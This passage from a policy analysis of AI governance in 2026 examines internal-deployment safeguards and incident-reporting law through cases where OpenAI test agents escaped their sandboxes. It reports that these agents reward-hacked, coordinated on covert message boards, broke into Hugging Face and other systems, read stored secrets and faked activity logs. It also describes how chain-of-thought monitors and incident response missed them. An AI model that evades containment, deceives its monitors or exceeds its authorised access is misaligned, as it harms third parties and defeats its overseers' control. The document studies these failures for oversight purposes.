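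Enforcement would be hardest for the versions limited to AI research, because someone must decide which work counts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, admit that they cannot precisely define work on capabilities. They propose that companies log all their computing, including which model each internal job used and which research jobs it launched, and that an outside auditor verify what the company reports from these logs. The auditor could use these records to check whether a model was used before its wait ended. A ban on everything except safety testing would be easier to check but would cost the company more.

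No version protects a model from theft during the wait. METR pointed out that just storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security risk, so security measures have to be in place before the wait begins.

Another objection is that American companies would lose ground to China. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. These replies are more convincing for a wait of weeks than for one of nine months, which could be longer than the research lead.

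Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a simpler rule, under which companies may use only publicly released models for internal research. Release would then be the checkpoint for internal research too. This would prevent a problem that AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* describes, in which a government or company holds back a release for safety reasons while staff keep using the model, widening the gap between internal and public models. But the rule would give companies a reason to release models early so they could use them for research. Read literally, it would also stop safety researchers from working with helpful-only models, which are too dangerous to release.

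## Checks inside the company, and how they worked at OpenAI in 2026

No American law yet makes a company wait before it uses a new model internally, and SB 53 largely lets each company decide what its safety framework contains. Protection therefore depends on what each company has promised and on what its staff do when something goes wrong. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, and the reports on the break-in show in unusual detail how such checks work in practice.

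### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on *risk reports*, published every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's released models. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either because it might act against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting or because it could automate research. A model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. If Anthropic concludes between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

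Those 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion, which may be well after staff begin using the model. The next risk report must explain how Anthropic decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still seems reasonable. The public gets this explanation after the model is in use, and any check before first use happens inside the company.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in the company's governance. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument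 that a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

Employees have some ways to object. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report a breach of the policy, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly update on reported breaches.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version commits it to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and otherwise to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic says it made the change because less careful companies would set the pace if a careful one stopped alone.

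At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached the framework's High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

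Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats misuse by people separately from dangers from the model itself. For misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. The rules are stricter for models that could greatly accelerate AI research or undermine human control. A "high-risk internal deployment" of such a model can start only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. At the higher capability levels, the company must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) had announced in September that it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal deployments.

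The framework does not identify the members of the governance function. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section on governance thin and criticises the company's continued reliance on internal judgement. Timing is also a problem for models used only inside the company, because Google DeepMind carries out its full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a model's first external deployment. To detect when the stricter rules apply to a purely internal model, it relies on lighter checks at the end of training and on evidence of how fast its own research is moving.

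METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among the companies with a published policy. Meta's framework of February 2025 dealt with internal risk mainly by restricting access. If a model reached the "high" risk level, Meta would not release it and would limit access to a core research team. That reduces the number of people who could misuse the model but does little about a model that misbehaves while the core team uses it.

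Anthropic and OpenAI both keep these policies separate from the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI's compliance document is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its Preparedness Framework can go further than the law requires. A company can therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking SB 53.

Companies also differ in when they monitor agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model reviewed the company's coding agents after each session and passed suspicious cases to people. Such a review can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour but cannot prevent a harmful action in that session. Anthropic's screening, by contrast, happens before an agent acts.

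| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an internal model comes under special rules | Anthropic judges it significantly riskier than models it has already analysed | It reaches the Critical threshold during development | It reaches certain capability levels and the internal use is high-risk |
| Who assesses the risk | Anthropic's experts, with outside reviewers in some cases | Safety Advisory Group | Company staff, with outside experts as needed |
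| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Role of the board | Usually informed after the decision | A committee oversees decisions | Governance bodies review changes to the framework |
| Monitoring of internal use | Screening before agents act on the main platform | Review after coding sessions, as of March 2026 | Added if a risk assessment finds that the model needs it |

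At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision also want what the model produces. A chief executive who approves a model for internal research is also responsible for how quickly that research advances. This is the self-review threat again, and neither company ordinarily requires the agreement of anyone who doesn't face it. The executive's interest does not make the decision careless, because the executive would also suffer the consequences of a serious accident.

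Stix and colleagues proposed a stronger separation in 2025. They wanted companies to test models for scheming before staff use them and to keep monitoring the models afterwards. An internal usage policy would state which people and AI systems could use a model, and for what. One team would handle the technical monitoring, while a separate oversight board would decide on access. They also recommended that companies share selected information with governments and plan with them for emergencies. In January 2026, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also argued for monitoring how AI companies use their own models.

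### From the first signs to the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. It switched off some of the safeguards used in customers' versions so that it could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to pass the test.

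OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives an almost day-by-day account of the company's decisions. The first problems appeared in May, during training, when agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Some also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling security incidents still did not know about the notes.

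On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were messaging each other through the software service and using it to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, but responders apparently did not discover this until 5 July.

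The agents continued for another week, until their heavy use brought the service down late on 4 July. This time the responders found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' login details, blocked the flaw the agents had exploited and brought a rebuilt version online. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the service. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

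The repair addressed one software flaw but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had just learned that models under test had taken control of part of its infrastructure. Two days later it resumed testing in a similar environment, although it says it did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containment. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

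Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. It concerned activity in OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from one of the company's credential stores. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had saved, and the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after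 the last major activity against Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They attribute around 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The research model was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at difficult tasks and work with other agents. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used it.

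### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to how the company trained the research model. The model sometimes earned rewards for answers it reached by cheating, and complex forms of cheating became more common over one training run. The model was then tested on ExploitGym, where some tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent more effort on a task were more likely to end up on the board.

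OpenAI describes the agents mainly as cheats looking for solutions online, but Wijk and his co-authors found that most agents already had an answer that would have passed. These agents believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents would have gained nothing by succeeding.

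OpenAI's explanation also points to missing safeguards. The company already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says it had concentrated them on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous uses. The monitors did not run on these tests. There was ample evidence in the agents' reasoning for them to detect, because some agents wrote explicitly that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then carried on.

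OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates what the older monitors would have done, because the company tuned its monitors after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, and then tested them on that behaviour. An alert was also not enough in June, when responders received it two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

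OpenAI accepts that it handled the early warnings badly. Of its two accounts of 26 August, the technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the public summary says they "should have". The second wording is easier to defend, because on 27 June the responders already knew that agents were communicating outside their assigned task and using a shared service to reach other systems. That was enough to show that the isolation had failed, whether or not they could foresee an attack on another company.

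### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

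The agreed scope covered the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration, but not the company's conduct. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, as well as the events in training in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. As a result, OpenAI's is the only available account of who knew about the message board in May, why the test continued on 27 June and how the company decided to restart testing on 7 July.

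The scope was also narrower than METR's idea of a proper investigation. METR had earlier listed questions that outsiders should answer after such an incident, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose in training. The agreement with OpenAI covered neither of these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. According to METR, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR itself had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

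OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though not their main conclusions.

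Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found several errors in its work. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

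A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and said legislators should consider requiring this for serious incidents if companies would not grant it. The criticism is fair about scope, since a crash investigator would ask why staff had ignored a warning, but it undervalues what the investigators obtained. They established how many agents took part and gave an account of the motive that went beyond OpenAI's, neither of which they could have done from a company summary.

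### Which failures an outside deployer would have shared

Some of the failures could have happened at any company that uses AI agents. A security firm that licensed GPT-5.6 Sol and ran ExploitGym in its own data centre could have installed the same software service with the same undiscovered flaws, let all its agents share login details and set them the same unsolvable tasks. Its on-call staff could also have misjudged an alert. These are ordinary weaknesses in security and incident handling, and separating developer from deployer would not remove them.

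However, the firm could not have used the research model, because OpenAI did not offer it to anyone. The firm would also have received Sol with the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers, which were stricter than those OpenAI had applied to its own use. OpenAI later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

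Part of that difference was unavoidable, because a filter that blocks hacking would have ruined a test of how well a model can hack. But OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning for signs of escape without affecting their scores. A customer might have asked why a product had no monitoring, whereas OpenAI's evaluators depended on their own company to decide that monitoring was needed.

Development and use also overlapped, which seldom happens when a company buys a finished product. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were using the first message board, and some of its agents started the second one during the July tests. The model brought a habit from training directly into the test environment. Checks before a public release might have caught the habit, or at least given OpenAI a reason to look for it.

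The warning in late May also weakens the argument that a single actor can investigate and correct its mistakes faster. OpenAI held all the information, but one team's observation did not reach the leaders who later needed it. This is Thompson's problem of many hands inside a single company. A vendor that knew its agents were escaping from their sandboxes would have had to decide what to tell its customers, though it might have told them nothing.

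It is harder to say how much OpenAI's multiple roles contributed to the decision of 27 June. The company wanted the test results, and stopping the run would have delayed them. But no published evidence shows that this influenced the on-call staff, and an outside deployer would also have wanted to finish its test. The clearer effect of OpenAI's multiple roles is that no other company had to be told about the alert. If the security firm had seen Sol's agents using a software service to reach other systems, it would have had good reason to ask OpenAI whether this was normal.

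Holding every role helped OpenAI once it understood the problem. It had the logs, could block the test throughout its research environment and could lock away the model, which no customer could have done. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. But their records were incomplete, and on 29 July they found another version of a model from that family still running and shut it down.

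### What OpenAI changed

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also introduced stronger sandboxes and more layers of network control, so that a flaw in one shared service should no longer be enough to let agents out. These measures address the weaknesses that an outside deployer might also have had.

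The expanded monitoring addresses the difference between how OpenAI treated its customers and how it treated itself. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models in the new Astra family, which are better at hacking, it requires monitoring for every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company in a hurry would have a reason to cut back on monitoring, and its customers wouldn't notice if it did.

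OpenAI also changed how responders handle the most severe alerts. They now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, before this change, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. If the new rule had covered the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

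The rule depends on how OpenAI defines a severe alert. The company is developing a severity scale, and its examples of behaviour that may require escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past security boundaries. The responders saw both on 27 June. OpenAI has also promised to specify who can pause or end a test, who must take part in the response and who can approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July before it understood what had happened. But the August plan gives these powers only to OpenAI's own people, and the company's Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee reviewed the remedies.

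The incident also revealed a weakness in the Preparedness Framework. The framework makes safeguards during development compulsory when a model reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI uses tests such as ExploitGym to measure a model's capabilities. Safeguards that depend on a test's result cannot protect anyone during that test. Google DeepMind's framework could have a similar gap, because it requires deployment safeguards for high-risk internal deployment but not for further development, and a company could classify a capability test as development.

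OpenAI has said it will revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. Its *Path to Astra* acknowledges that a model can take harmful actions of its own both during internal development and after release. In September, the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its *Safety overview* at the time reported stricter isolation for internal work and encryption of saved versions of the model. The pause and the cost of monitoring suggest that OpenAI was willing to slow its own research, but they don't show how well its staff will respond to the next ambiguous alert.

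Another case at OpenAI offers better evidence that internal checks can work. The company had given a few staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI says that monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under continued monitoring. Here, too, the company was developer, deployer and user, and the only account is its own. Unlike in the ExploitGym case, OpenAI was monitoring the model from the start and stopped using it when the monitoring found a problem.

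## Reporting incidents when one company sees, judges and reports them

A company that finds its own model misbehaving has to decide whether to tell anyone outside. Incident-reporting laws are meant to limit that choice. Someone has to notice the event, decide whether it meets the legal definition and file a report, and someone else should then check the report against other evidence. For high-risk systems, EU law divides this work between two companies and a public authority. When the developer, deployer and user are the same company, that company does everything through filing the report and holds most of the evidence needed to check it.

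### Two reports or one

Suppose an update to the hiring tool makes it reject almost every applicant over 50. The employer must first ask whether this is a *serious incident*, which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
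- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring, so the update probably qualifies under the third heading.

If the employer bought the tool, Article 26 requires it to report the incident immediately to the vendor, and then to any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Article 73 requires the vendor to report to the authority as well, once it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after it or the employer became aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor must investigate, but it must inform the authority before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days after the vendor reports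 to take appropriate measures. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning that lets authorities identify harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers, and to some extent users, accountable. Both purposes are easier to achieve when the vendor and the employer are separate companies. The authority then hears from an employer inclined to blame the tool and a vendor inclined to blame how the employer used it. If only one of them reports, the authority can ask the other why it didn't.

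If the employer built the tool itself, the recruiter who spots the problem tells an engineer, and their managers decide whether it amounts to discrimination or a run of weak applications from older people. The authority receives only the company's account, or no report at all. Rejected applicants can still complain, but each sees only their own decision and can't tell that the pattern of rejections changed on the day of the update.

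Read literally, the duty to report under Article 73 does not cover a tool that an employer builds for itself. The duty applies to providers of high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", and the employer only puts its tool into service. The employer would still have to inform the authority as a deployer under Article 26, but Article 73's outer time limits and its rule against altering the evidence would not apply. This gap may be a drafting mistake, and nobody has tested the literal reading. Both articles depend on the high-risk rules, which don't start to apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

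### The rules for frontier models

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the reporting chain is shorter even when several companies are involved. Article 55 requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not require business customers to tell the provider or the AI Office when such a model causes harm. The AI Office has partly made up for this by launching a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, as Mätzler reports. That last channel does not help when a model stays inside one company, because no other company builds on it.

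Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice gives signatories fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights obligations. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

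The Code also suggests ways for a company to learn of incidents, such as reading police and media reports, checking incident databases, and making it easy for customers and users to get in touch. These all depend on people outside the company having encountered the model. For an internal model, the company relies on its own monitoring and staff.

If a reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, it also matters whose awareness counts. At OpenAI, one team knew about the agents' notes to each other more than a month before the leaders who handled security incidents did. If the two groups had been a vendor and its customer, a dated email between them would show when the vendor found out. Inside one company, the evidence of that date is in internal messages, which a regulator has to know to ask for.

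American states use a narrower term, the *critical safety incident*. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report one to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, with essentially the same definition. These laws cover internal use because the definition does not depend on whether the company has released the model. California's reporting form must also ask whether the incident involved internal use.

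| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Does it cover a purely internal model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Literally no, though the deployer's duty under Article 26 remains |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents with systemic-risk models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if the model counts as placed on the market |
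| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes |

### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

The state laws cover internal models, but very few events meet their definition of an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

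The fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had got around their restrictions, but they might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when the outside investigators published their findings. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the findings included agents faking parts of their own activity logs.

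Arnold and Llerena are probably right that the law's exclusion for certain evaluations doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception of its own staff. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. Arnold and Llerena consider the incident remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law is meant to address. Someone could answer that the risk of future catastrophes does look greater when about 700 agents jointly attack another company after working out that they probably had no permission. But the company makes this judgement first, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that the risk has not materially increased. It must also decide before an investigation, although it often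 takes one to establish whether an incident reveals deception or greater danger, and the purpose of a report is to start one.

California's Office of Emergency Services agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' findings came out 16 days later. The Office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless announced an investigation into the break-in.

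Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The definition makes that hard to find out, because an absence of reports could mean either that nothing has qualified or that companies have not reported what did. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition, and the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois will not change that.

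California would also have learned little from a report, which needs to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings and when the company planned to restart testing. OpenAI later answered many of these questions in its own reports, but no state law required it to.

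### Why the next Hugging Face might not be reportable in the EU

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The case for reporting it depended on two circumstances that another incident could lack.

One is that a released model took part. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties under the Act for that model. But nearly all the agents ran on the unreleased research model. If OpenAI had run the test with that model alone, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but OpenAI could have argued that it had no duties to the AI Office for a model it had never put on the market. That argument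 would fail if the research model shared its large pre-training run with a model on sale in Europe.

Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Code binds only the companies that signed it. A company that had not signed could decide that a limited theft of data fits none of the four kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49).

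Some lawyers doubt that the reporting rules covered even the Hugging Face case. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside them because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The duty to report is therefore weakest for the incidents from which a regulator could learn most, because a company's most capable models are usually unreleased and it tests them with the fewest safeguards.

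### A wiki, a software registry and a health portal

The Hugging Face incident was the easiest of OpenAI's 2026 incidents to classify, because another company had been broken into and had disclosed it publicly. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier.

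Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relies on Reuters, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirming that a report had arrived. He would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, says that OpenAI did not report the incident. The Next Web's account is more specific because it names an official who confirmed the filing. If it is right, the report may still have come months after the event, and without the date outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI avoided "undue delay".

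The wiki case also shows how the Code's deadlines depend on harm. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage. When agents set up a private channel on somebody else's website, it is a clear sign that a company has lost track of them, but it doesn't fit well into any of the Code's categories. The closest is a serious cybersecurity breach, and a company could reasonably argue that posting on an abandoned wiki is not one.

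The record is clearer for RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

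If OpenAI's account is correct, there was probably nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt to exploit a flaw might not count as a serious incident, because it would have to lead to harm. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. The lack of a report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law, but the case shows that the duty achieves little when the facts are in dispute. The best evidence of what the agents were trying to do is in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI relied on those records when it decided it had nothing to report.

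In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. Before that, the breach had gone unnoticed at OpenAI for very roughly two months. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

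A month is twice California's limit for reporting to the Office of Emergency Services and six times the Code's limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. But none of the AI laws discussed here requires a company to tell the victim, so under them the news would have reached Canberra sooner only if a regulator had chosen to pass it on. When a vendor's product causes damage at a customer's site, the two companies have a contract and know whom to contact, but an organisation attacked by an escaped internal model has usually never dealt with the model's developer.

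### What the AI Office can do with a thin report

The AI Office can require documents and information beyond what a company volunteers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Because of this last power, a request for information puts more pressure on a company to be complete and accurate than an incident report whose contents the company chooses.

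The first formal requests, on 24 August, went to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. A second round, to OpenAI and Anthropic, concerned the incidents, and news of it came on 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Anthropic received a request because a Claude model had got onto the internet during a test and broken into the systems of three other organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), drawing on Euronews, reports that the AI Office had not been satisfied with the documents the two companies first volunteered.

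According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Months after the break-in, the regulator still had to ask the companies for a count of incidents, even though a reporting duty was in force.

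In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. If the Commission takes that view, it would rely on the duty to assess and reduce risks and would not have to prove that the companies reported late.

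Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to use its full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Information requests do not remove that dependence. A company takes a greater risk by answering falsely than by staying silent, but the AI Office still needs a way to detect a false answer.

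The US federal government has no equivalent power, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it assigned a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process. Federal agencies published voluntary incident-response practices the next day (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

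### How outsiders found out

| Incident | When it happened | How people outside the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | July 2026 | The victim detected it and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause on 21 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it in September |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Outside researchers reported it in September |
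| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 2026 | OpenAI emailed the Australian government in September |
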